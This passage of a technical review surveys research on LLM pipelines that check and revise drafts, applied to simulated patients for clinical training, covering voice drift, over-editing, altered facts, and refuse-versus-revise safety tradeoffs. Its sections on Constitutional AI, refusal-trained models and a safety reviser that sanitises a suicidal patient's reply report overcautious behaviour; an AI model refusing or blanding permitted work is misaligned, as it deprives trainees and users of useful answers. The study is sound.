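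In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) varied the checker's prompt and kept the reviser fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated text for an online shop from English into German, Claude Opus 4.5 listed the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected only the listed errors. They scored translations with COMET-22, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference translation.

| Checker's prompt | Score after revision |
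|---|---|
| No revision | 86.39 |
| Standard error-finding prompt | 86.47 |
| With a detailed rubric and rules for editing | 86.57 |
| With similar past translations as well | 89.93 |

Better instructions made almost no difference to the German translations, although they raised the score for Chinese by about a point. Nearly all of the gain in German came from examples of the shop's own wording, which gave the checker something to compare the draft with. In role-play, a case file and the patient's earlier answers would serve a similar purpose. If the checker receives only the reply and a longer list of rules, it may help the reviser as little as better instructions helped in German.

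*RefineBench* (2025) also suggests that outside information helps revision. On its 1,000 problems from 11 fields, most models gained little from five rounds of revising their own answers unaided, but most improved substantially when given feedback on what was wrong.

In the translation study, one model finding and fixing errors in the same call scored lower than two models splitting the task in German, Chinese and Spanish. The single call scored higher in French, Italian and Japanese, by 0.02 to 0.61 points. In German, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.38 when it did both steps and 89.93 when it only found the errors and Sonnet 4.5 fixed them. In Chinese, the scores were 88.70 and 90.80. Because the reviser also changed, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of splitting the task. Splitting does let a designer restrict the reviser to the listed errors.

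### Whether a different model revises better

Some evidence suggests that models are unreliable at checking their own work. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), models acting as judges tended to score their own answers higher than the reference judgments did, although larger models did so less. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same errors in a model's own output and in text from outside. On average, the models missed 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in outside text, while Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%.

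Neither result shows that the reviser must be a different model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models fixed errors more easily when the errors no longer appeared as their own output, and a separate call to the same model can present the draft as someone else's text.

A separate call may not help much by itself, though. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The study scored each method by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct. Reviewing in a new session scored 28.6% and reviewing in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, mainly because it found fewer of the planted errors.

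A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same material to reviewer models from other companies. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not significantly better than Claude in a new session. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so coming from a different company did not make up for its lower ability.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors in total, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But on the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, close to the mixed pair's 56.6%. GPT-5.4's greater ability could therefore explain much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews.

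The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The answer key was in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English in the run that produced these figures, so the matching program may have undercounted the errors it found. Song also could not check Claude's recorded reviews against its raw output. The study measured only whether reviewers found errors, while a reviser must also fix them without damaging the rest of the text.

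Self-preference could also do harm at that stage if a model tended to reject changes to its own text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with 85 drafts by four mid-sized models. Each draft broke a rule such as "write in capital letters", and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the error without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a model from another family judged the edit in a new conversation.

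The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) gives no sign that models favor their own text. In 38 of their 39 rejections, the writers cited a flaw in the edit, such as spoiling a limerick's rhyme. In the other, the writer simply preferred the original.

The comparison models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, depending on whose drafts they judged, so the average partly depends on which models were paired. The edits also required little subjective judgment. Judging whether a simulated patient sounds natural is much closer to the quality judgments in which models favour their own writing, and Guey and Bougault did not test that kind of rule.

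For persona rules, the evidence supports choosing the reviser by how well it edits, not by whether it comes from another company. Llama's success in revising its own drafts also supports this. The case for using a different model as the checker is a little stronger, since different models detect different errors. But a second checker adds its own false alarms. In Song's follow-up, about 7% of the other models' false reports were claims that a real tool or feature did not exist, apparently because the reviewer lacked information about it. A checker that does not recognise a new medicine in the case file could make the same mistake.

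### When another round helps

The earlier formula for repeated revision assumes that the rates of repair and damage, f and d, stay constant. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the checking program was always right and the loop stopped at the first success. The reviser therefore never received a good draft, so d was zero and extra rounds could not lower the success rate. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's drafts with the exact word count and all the required words rose from 5.2% before revision to 32.4% after one revision, 84.3% after three and 99.6% after eight.

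Even under these conditions, f did not stay constant for weaker models. On the rules about particular words, Llama 3.1 8B repaired about 10% of its remaining failures in the first round and less than 1% in the eighth. Later rounds often failed because the model repeated itself. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the group of rules, it returned a text identical to one that had already failed. About 50% to 70% of failed runs ended with the same text three times in a row.

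Runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after allowing for how far they still were from the target. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded. A system can detect an exact repeat by comparing two strings, so it could stop revising when it finds one and send a fallback reply.

A revision system could also delete earlier attempts from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested this on drafts that had already repeated an earlier attempt. They kept the current text and its feedback but removed the rest of the conversation. On the word-count tasks, Llama's eventual success rose from 10.8% to 21.7% and GLM-4's from 3.3% to 8.3%. With other models and rules, deleting the history sometimes made an immediate repeat more likely and usually changed final success very little. Self-Refine keeps the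 whole history to prevent repeated mistakes, but these results suggest that the history can also contribute to them.

Another round of revision can make a draft worse if the checker makes mistakes. After one round of corrections in the translation study, Wang and Wu asked seven models whether the German text still contained errors. The models flagged between 5.1% and 31.8% of the same 4,031 corrected segments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had made the corrections, flagged the most. Wang and Wu did not establish how many of these reports were right, but the models clearly disagreed about how many segments needed another round.

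Each model then revised the segments it had flagged. The average score fell with five of the seven models, stayed the same with one, and rose by 0.14 with Sonnet 4.5. GPT OSS 120B had the worst result, lowering the average by 1.86 points even though it flagged only 5.1% of segments. If the other segments stayed the same, the ones it rewrote lost more than 30 points each on average. A model that flags few segments can therefore still lower the average considerably if it revises them badly.

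Other experiments without reliable feedback show similar limits. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on profile-based conversations, a single reviser covering facts, persona and coherence raised the overall score from 56.8 to 67.5, but after repeated rounds the score fell to 61.2. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of revision on a set of test questions. A model revising its own answers stopped improving almost immediately. A draft from another model helped only if that model was stronger, and only in the first round.

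A text can also stop changing and still be wrong. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), models repeatedly polished scientific writing, and the changes quickly became small as the text approached the style the model tends to produce. A simulated patient's reply could likewise stop changing while still containing a symptom she should not have mentioned.

Later rounds of revision can help even when the first does little. *GameAnything* (2026) had models build computer games and then improve them. The first round raised Qwen3.8-Flash's score by only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance, but after three rounds the gain had reached 14.8 points. Later rounds probably help less in role-play, because a patient's two-sentence reply has fewer separate faults to fix than a game does. Even for games, starting with a better model was cheaper and produced a slightly higher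 score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 without any revision for $0.26 per task, while Qwen3.8-Flash ended at 50.0 for $1.90.

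## How a reviser spoils an acceptable draft

A trainee asks a depressed patient how she has been sleeping, and the draft reply is, "I haven't slept properly since March." The reply breaks no rule, so a good reviser would return it unchanged. But revision can spoil it in several ways, and a remedy for one fault may not help with another. Researchers have mostly studied these faults in film ratings, personal stories, radiology reports and similar texts. Their results suggest which faults to look for in role-play, but not how often they will occur.

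### Drift towards the reviser's own defaults

A model that reconsiders an answer may move it towards what it would usually write, whether or not the answer was wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested this by having people and models first do a task, then see it again with their own answer, which they could keep or change. They received no new information, so any consistent gain or loss had to come from the revision.

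One task, a subjective one, was to rate 908 film reviews from 1 to 10 for how positive they were. The score was the average squared difference between each answer and the rating attached to the review, so lower is better. Another task had 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematics.

| | Rating error, first pass | Rating error, second pass | Change in error | Maths accuracy, first pass | Maths accuracy, second pass |
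|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | +5.1% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | +8.4% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | +11.5% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | +14.8% | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | +29.2% | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| People (average) | 2.431 | 1.997 | −17.8% | 83.0% | 88.0% |

After revision, every model's ratings were worse and people's were better, which left people about level with the models. People had more room to improve because their first ratings were further off, but the three most accurate people also improved, from 1.602 to 1.205.

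On the mathematics questions, and on a third task about the order of events, the models' scores changed by no more than 3%. The researchers also ran each task ten times to compare revising an answer with answering again. Revision led to worse ratings for all five models. On the other two tasks, only Claude showed differences too large to attribute to chance. With revision, it did slightly worse at mathematics and slightly better on the order of events.

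The models changed wrong mathematics answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. But they changed bad ratings only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often as good ones. The researchers suggest that the revised ratings then moved towards each model's default. They found this kind of movement in the models' explanations of their mathematics answers, which became more like what the same model wrote when it started afresh, while people's explanations became slightly less like it. However, accuracy hardly changed on that task, and the researchers did not rule out other causes for the losses on ratings.

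An appendix repeats the mathematics test with newer models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The appendix has no film ratings, so the losses of 5% to 29% on those come only from older models.

A persona's voice is more like the film ratings than the mathematics, because there is no answer key for how a particular woman would describe her nights. A flat or odd way of speaking is by definition far from a model's default, and a reviser that drifted toward that default might write, "I've really been struggling to sleep since March, and it's been exhausting." This reply has the right date and obeys both rules, but it makes a withdrawn patient explain her feelings fluently to a stranger.

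Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested this more directly by having GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, all three models shifted all 13 measured features of style in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% on average and first-person pronouns by 9%. Words got longer, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. A prompt that said only "rewrite" had almost the same effect, so the shift did not depend on asking for an improvement.

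Some of these shifts would be especially unwelcome in the role of a depressed patient. Words for emotions became 14% more common, although a patient with a flat manner names few feelings. Contractions fell most in transcripts of speech, which are closer to a patient's answers than the written stories. The narrators also used more phrases like "looking back" and fewer words like "because", as if they had already made sense of what had happened to them, which a patient in the middle of an illness usually hasn't done. A check on content would miss most of these shifts because the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning. They scored 0.84 to 0.90 on an automatic measure of similarity, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

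People wrote these stories. A simulated patient's draft already comes from a model, so it may have less voice to lose. A reviser with one fault to fix may also change less than a model that has to rewrite a whole story.

Asking for minimal edits only partly protects a draft. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 with revisions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. Each essay came with an expert's feedback. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models, when told to make only minimal edits, cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

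Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Asking for a specific error.** The prompt in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged them to disagree. With a neutral prompt that allowed a change only where the model found a specific error, they revised film ratings much less often. The losses shrank but did not disappear.
- **Saying which answers are right.** When the researchers told models whether each mathematics answer was correct, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of the correct ones. A gate gives a reviser similar information, but with mistakes.
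- **Asking for the author's voice.** In van Nuenen's study, an instruction to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average shift by 32%. The effect on emotion words and word length fell by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected and used slightly more contractions than the authors had. Van Nuenen suggests that such instructions are better at stopping a model from adding polish than at making it keep what it tends to remove.
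- **Supplying expert feedback.** In the essay study, the emotional tone shifted less when the prompt included the expert's comments.

Repairing the voice afterwards looks less promising. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written text to match their own style, but the result was still closer to the model's writing than to what they wrote unaided. A second reviser is unlikely to restore a patient's voice if people can't fully restore their own.

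### Over-editing text that needs no correction

A reviser can over-edit a reply without changing its general character. For example, it might change a role-played patient's "I haven't slept properly since March" to "I have not slept properly since March." One such edit hardly matters, but after twenty the patient's speech sounds as formal as a letter.

*CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models edit text that has no errors. The collection was Chinese professional writing on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Part of it was error-free, so the ideal number of edits there was zero. The table gives the number of edits per 100 characters on that part. In the two-stage method, the model corrected the language first and then checked the facts using search results. The single-pass method with search did both at once.

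| Model | One prompt, no search | One pass with search | Two stages | Planned edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

At these rates, a faultless paragraph of 466 characters, the average length in the whole collection, would receive between 0.7 and 5.4 edits. The two-stage prompts included instructions to correct only clear errors and not to add or delete words to make a sentence smoother. The models often edited for style anyway, giving reasons such as "more formal" or "more standard".

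Kai and colleagues argue that correcting a text twice compounds over-editing. Splitting the work into two stages more than doubled Kimi-K2.5's over-editing rate, which fits this well, and raised GLM-4.7's a little. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, one pass with search already produced about as much over-editing as two stages, so the search results, or the job of checking facts, probably caused most of their extra edits. A reviser that receives a long case file might likewise make more changes.

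The remedy in the last column makes the model list the places to check before it edits, then work through them one at a time. A program accepts an edit only if the words to be replaced occur exactly once in the text. Kai and colleagues report that this cut DeepSeek's edit rate by about 64% compared with one pass with search. Compared with the plain prompt, it cut DeepSeek's rate by only 15% and GLM-4.7's by more than half, but more than doubled Qwen3's. The experiment does not separate the effect of the list from the effect of the program's check.

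A to-do list is probably excessive for a two-sentence reply, where the checker's list of faults can serve the same purpose.

People seem to make the opposite mistake, leaving drafts alone when they need changes. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. When the surgeons could type directly into the draft, they left 110 of 144 answers untouched. One surgeon kept a draft that recommended waiting one week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because the advice was "not completely wrong". An instruction to leave drafts alone could make a model leave too many errors in place, so a team that tries one should measure the repair rate f as well as the damage rate d.

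### Changed facts and lost doubt

The revised line, "I haven't slept since March," differs from the draft by one word. But nobody goes months without sleep, so the trainee may conclude that the patient exaggerates and discount her other answers.

*TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found changes of this kind in chest X-ray reports. A specialised model wrote each report from the image and the patient's history, and a general language model then refined it. In one version, the general model had to rearrange the findings in a fixed order, starting with medical devices and the heart and moving outwards. In the other, it had to keep only the abnormal findings.

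One draft read "No significant change in cardiomediastinal silhouette and pulmonary edema", meaning that the outline of the heart and the fluid in the lungs looked the same as before. When GPT-4 Turbo rearranged the draft, it wrote "No pulmonary edema", which reported the fluid as absent rather than unchanged.

The rule on order may have contributed to this error. The prompt required the model to keep the sentences exactly the same, but it also put the heart and oedema under separate headings. The draft covered both in one sentence, so the model had to split it, and the second half kept "no" but lost "significant change". A reviser that has to shorten a patient's sentences could easily make the same mistake, turning "I haven't noticed any change in my appetite or the headaches" into "I haven't had headaches."

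In the other version, a draft said that a patchy area "may reflect" fluid around the lung, a collapsed section of lung or inhaled material. Llama 3 8B listed all three as findings. A reviser would make the same error with a simulated patient if it changed "I might have lost a bit of weight" to "I've lost weight", which would give the trainee a symptom of depression that the patient never confirmed.

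Even a revision that Mondal and colleagues present as a success changed facts in the draft. The draft described a catheter tip in the lower part of a large vein and a small area of collapsed lung. GPT-4 Turbo changed the tip's location to the middle of the vein and left out the collapsed lung.

These are individual examples, and the study gives no rate for such errors. A radiologist graded 100 rearranged reports, but only for changed order, added findings and missing findings. By those criteria, 92 of GPT-4 Turbo's reports had no errors, compared with 66 of Llama 3 8B's.

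To fix these errors, the researchers split Llama's task between two prompts. The first put the sentences into categories, and the second joined them into a paragraph without altering them. This raised the number of error-free reports from 66 to 85. Most of the gain came from eliminating added findings as a main fault, which they had been in 12 reports. Reports with a changed order fell only from 18 to 14. A second radiologist gave the same grade 92% of the time. The result suggests that a reviser invents less when each call has less to do, but it doesn't show whether the split also preserves words like "may".

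A reviser can remove a writer's doubt even when its instruction has nothing to do with content. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the advantages, but it kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

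Some automatic checks would miss these errors. For example, the program in the ambulance study compares medical terms, so it would miss the error in the X-ray report, where "pulmonary edema" appears in both versions. A second program could list every negation, number, date and word of doubt that appears in only one version. Many of these differences would be harmless, so a model or a person would still have to judge them. The list would also have included the missing "properly" if the designer had thought to add words of degree.

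### Acting on a mistaken criticism

Sometimes a reviser spoils a draft by following a wrong instruction. Suppose the patient's file says that she has slept badly since March and, on another line, gives "Start date: May" for her tablets. The trainee asks when her sleep trouble started, and the draft correctly answers March. A checker that matches "started" with "Start date" will report an error, and a reviser that follows the report will change the answer to "I haven't slept properly since May."

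*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (Ekekezie, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a false criticism of this type. In one scenario, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug and used to take 15 mg. An assistant proposes 25 mg, and its instructions require it to name the "previous dose" to return to if the patient has side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. But a field labelled "Previous Dose" in the file contains 15 mg, and a critic who relies on that label will call 20 mg a mistake.

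The model under test read the whole exchange and decided whether the criticism was correct. Ekekezie wrote ten scenarios in three versions each, which made 30 test items:

- The draft is right and the criticism is wrong.
- The draft is wrong, and the critic explains why.
- The draft is wrong, and the critic is right but gives no useful explanation.

The test covered six models at different levels of reasoning (how much work a model does before it answers), making 21 combinations of model and level. Each combination judged every item 20 times. The main score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of correct criticisms a model accepts and the share of mistaken ones it rejects. A model that always agreed with the critic would score 0.5.

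Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156. It rejected none of the mistaken criticisms and accepted only 31% of the correct ones, so it did worse than a model that ignored the content. At its highest reasoning level, it scored 0.942. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 0.94 at every level tested. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher still, from 0.979 to 1.000, but it had helped write the test items.

Across the 21 combinations, the models endorsed a mistaken criticism in 1,310 of 4,200 trials (31%). In 870 of these, the model's explanation did not mention the right reading of "previous". In another 431, the model stated the right reading but followed the label anyway. In one explanation, the model granted that returning to the current value would be correct in practice, but still accepted the criticism because the draft had called that value "previous".

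More reasoning was the most effective remedy for GPT-5.2, although choosing Gemini 3 Pro worked at least as well. Ekekezie also removed the labels the critic had attached to each error, such as "hallucinations" and a level of risk. Balanced accuracy rose clearly for four of the 21 combinations, by 0.042 to 0.115. However, the only clear gains on a single version of the scenarios came from accepting correct criticisms that lacked an explanation, so it is uncertain whether removing the labels protects correct drafts.

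Ekekezie recommends stating what such words refer to at every stage. He did not test this, but it takes little effort. A case file can include "poor sleep began in March" and "tablets began in May" instead of a general heading like "Start date".

The experiment covers ten scenarios built around one ambiguous word, and the models judged criticisms without rewriting anything, so it can't show how many good drafts a complete system would spoil. The risk may be greater in a system that tells its reviser to fix every reported breach, since some reports will be false, as in the ambulance study. A reviser for a simulated patient should therefore be allowed to answer that the draft is already correct, if it has enough of the case file to tell.

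### Removing more than the instruction covers

Suppose the draft reads "\*looks down\* I haven't slept properly since March", and the checker asks the reviser to delete the stage direction. The reviser returns "I haven't slept properly", so the trainee loses the date. This is a failed repair because the draft did need revising. If the draft had contained no stage direction and the checker had flagged one by mistake, the same cut would be damage.

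The eye surgeons met this problem when they could not edit the draft directly and had to tell GPT-4o what to change. They gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and Sharma and colleagues identified five (about 4%) that the model did not carry out as intended. When told to "remove from eating onwards", GPT-4o also deleted two sentences that the surgeon wanted to keep. In another case it deleted the second sentence instead of the third, and in another it deleted only one of the two sentences it was asked to remove. The researchers found these cases by reading the answers and talking to the surgeons, so they may have missed some.

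In the radiology study, the models had to remove normal findings from 100 reports, and they sometimes removed abnormal ones too. One radiologist found abnormal findings missing from 8 of GPT-4 Turbo's reports, 10 of Llama 3 8B's and 37 of Llama 2 13B's, and judged all the reports from the first two models safe. A second radiologist agreed about safety in every case, but the two radiologists' grades for the errors matched hardly more often than would be expected by chance, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

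Models can delete material even when told to add some. In the essay study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to expand a paragraph in which a student compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. It replaced the film's title with "futuristic fiction". A reviser may also delete a patient's incidental details, such as the television programme she watches at four in the morning, because no rule requires the reply to include them.

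The checker should quote the whole passage to delete. This should work better than giving a sentence's position, because the reviser doesn't have to count. Quoting only one word, as in "from eating onwards", can leave the end of the cut unclear.

Sharma and colleagues' interface showed deletions in red and additions in green, and the surgeons could go back to an earlier version or type "undo". According to the researchers, this helped the surgeons catch and correct errors quickly. In a live interview, nobody sees the draft and the revision before the trainee reads the reply. A program could catch some errors by rejecting any revision that deletes words the checker did not quote.

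## Revising for safety, and when to block instead

Breaking a persona rule usually does little harm. A stiff phrase or a misplaced symptom makes a practice interview less useful, so a team can judge revision by counting the errors it fixes and the errors it adds. Counting is not enough for safety rules, because a bad reply to someone who is thinking about suicide could contribute to a death, and one such error can outweigh hundreds of clumsy replies. The team therefore has to decide how bad each error is, and that decision can change whether it should revise a draft at all.

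### Comparing the cost of sending, revising and blocking

A system that suspects a draft can send it anyway, revise it, or block it and send a stock message. To compare these options, multiply the cost of each bad outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected cost. The numbers in this example are fictional:

- An unsafe reply that reaches the user costs 1,000 points.
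- Blocking costs 10 points, because the user loses a reply that may have been useful.
- Revising costs 1 point in delay and clumsier wording.
- The reviser makes 90% of unsafe drafts safe and 0.1% of safe drafts unsafe.

If q is the probability that the draft is unsafe, sending it costs 1,000q and blocking it costs 10. Revising it costs:

1,000 × (0.1q + 0.001(1 − q)) + 1

| Chance that the draft is unsafe (q) | Send | Revise | Block | Cheapest |
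|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 10 | Send |
| 1% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 10 | Revise |
| 5% | 50.0 | 7.0 | 10 | Revise |
| 20% | 200.0 | 21.8 | 10 | Block |

Sending loses the fewest points when q is below about 0.2%, and blocking loses the fewest when q is above about 8%. If the rule instead concerns the persona and a breach loses only 20 points, revising never loses more than 3 points, so blocking is never the best choice, even for a draft that certainly breaks the rule.

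A second check after the revision can make revising worthwhile for riskier drafts. Suppose this check catches 90% of unsafe revisions, wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, and blocks whatever it rejects. At q = 20%, the expected loss falls from 21.8 to about 3.8, well below the loss from blocking. If the draft is certainly unsafe, the expected loss is still about 12, so the system should block it without revising it. The check helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the reviser.

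*SafeBehavior* (2025) describes a similar three-way choice, in which only drafts of uncertain safety go to revision.

The 0.1% damage rate matters a great deal in this example. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, a team would have to check about 3,000 revisions of safe drafts and find none damaged.

The harm from blocking also depends on what the user receives instead. Someone in a crisis who reads "I can't discuss this" may give up looking for help. A stock message that gives a crisis line's number does much less harm, and may be better than anything the reviser would write.

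### Critique, revision and separate correctors

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticise each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it. They repeated this for four rounds, each time choosing one of 16 principles at random. In one example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises this answer as an invasion of privacy, and the rewritten answer advises against the idea. The rewrite keeps nothing useful from the first answer, so it is closer to a replacement than an edit.

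The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Automatic scores for harmlessness kept rising in later rounds, while scores for helpfulness fell. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. With larger models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference. A reviser that discards most of the answer may not need to identify the fault precisely. A simulated patient's reviser has to keep most of the draft, so it depends more on accurate criticism.

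The model that Bai and colleagues trained on these revisions was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but also less helpful.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, instead trained a separate model to correct finished answers. Each training example contained a question, an answer and a corrected answer. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators wrote the corrections, leaving answers that already met the standard unchanged. The researchers first trained the corrector to copy answers, which improved its later performance. A corrector trained once could revise the answers of many other models.

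Ji and colleagues tested it on 11 drafting models. The table shows how the 7B corrector changed scores on HarmfulQA, a set of questions that invite harmful answers.

| Drafting model | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +16.3% | +28.0% |
| Claude 2 | +69.4% | +42.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | +38.2% | +70.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −5.7% | +22.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −6.6% | +4.1% |
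| Average of all 11 | +16.1% | +26.4% |

Llama 2 70B Chat had already had extensive safety training, so the corrector had little to fix and made the model's answers less helpful. But on another set of questions, the same corrector made the model's answers 5.2% more helpful, and a larger 13B corrector did not reduce helpfulness on either set.

A separate corrector did not always beat simpler methods. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% when the 7B corrector revised them. Harmlessness rose by 15.3% with self-criticism and 26.9% with the corrector. Self-criticism lowered harmlessness by 11.6% for Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training.

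The 7B corrector also raised empathy scores by an average of 82.5% on a set of emotional conversations. This would be welcome in a support chatbot, but in role-play it could make a withdrawn patient sound like a counsellor.

Later correctors are designed to change less of the text that is already good. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, copying the good sentences and rewriting the others. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) rewards a rewriter for leaving safe, high-quality text unchanged and making unsafe text safe, though it uses the rewriter to train models rather than to revise live replies.

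### Safe completions

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5, training it to write safe and useful answers itself, so no reviser was necessary (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). OpenAI's earlier models had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI trained GPT-5 by judging its answers instead. The model can answer in full, give only general information, or decline and suggest something else.

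During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer with a serious violation has s = 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a high reward if it offers a good alternative to what the user asked for, because that can count as helpful. But a fully helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.5) earns more than a perfectly safe answer that is barely helpful (h = 0.2, s = 1).

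In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On clearly harmful requests, the two models were about equally safe overall, but the safe-completion model's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

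Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts, using their own judgment of what was safe. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's answer more helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model trained to refuse. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference. But a team should record how serious each failure is, because unsafe replies can become less harmful even when their number stays the same.

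Some newer work still uses refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decisions about when to refuse, but tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Recent tests of rewriting

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested how often rewriting only the problematic words makes an unsafe text safe. It used each of fourteen safety models to locate those words. With the smallest limit on how much could change, 10.9% to 37.6% of the texts became safe on average, depending on the model. With the largest limit, the range was 40.9% to 60.7%.

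The averages combine very different results from the three sets of texts. When ShieldGemma 27B located the words and the limit was largest, 85.0% of unsafe texts in one set became safe, but only 10.1% in another. Some texts are probably unsafe because of a few words, and others because of the whole idea.

If the reviser in the example repaired only half of the unsafe drafts, revising would have the lowest expected loss only when q was between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The system should block riskier drafts.

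*Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested revision with newer models, for usefulness rather than safety. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote 256 replies by eight models that had been working on tasks for a user. The share of replies that failed the user fell from 52% to 36% overall, from 72% to 47% for Claude Opus 5, and from 25% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rewriter had a record of the work, so it could add missing explanations. A second model can evidently still improve the replies of strong models, but a 36% failure rate would be far too high for a safety rule.

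None of these experiments involved role-play, and there appears to be no published test of a safety reviser on simulated patients, so the evidence about how one would handle them is indirect.

### A simulated patient who is suicidal

Health workers already practise with simulated suicidal patients. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) asked 20 nurses and nursing assistants in French psychiatric units to write a safety plan with a simulated patient. A safety plan covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make the home safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the patient, Sophie Moreau, a 30-year-old in hospital after an aborted suicide attempt.

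The staff rated her resemblance to a human 7.55 out of 10. After about 20 minutes with her, their willingness to look after actively suicidal patients rose from 6.65 to 7.75 out of 10. The study had no control group and did not assess whether her answers were clinically accurate.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) includes a patient who is harder to read, 24-year-old Katrina. She mentions thoughts of self-harm but plays them down, and she opens up gradually if the trainee shows empathy.

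Suppose a trainee asks a simulated patient whether she has thought about ending her life, and the drafted reply is "Most nights. I've picked a day." A safety reviser changes it to "I've been having some dark thoughts, but I know people care about me."

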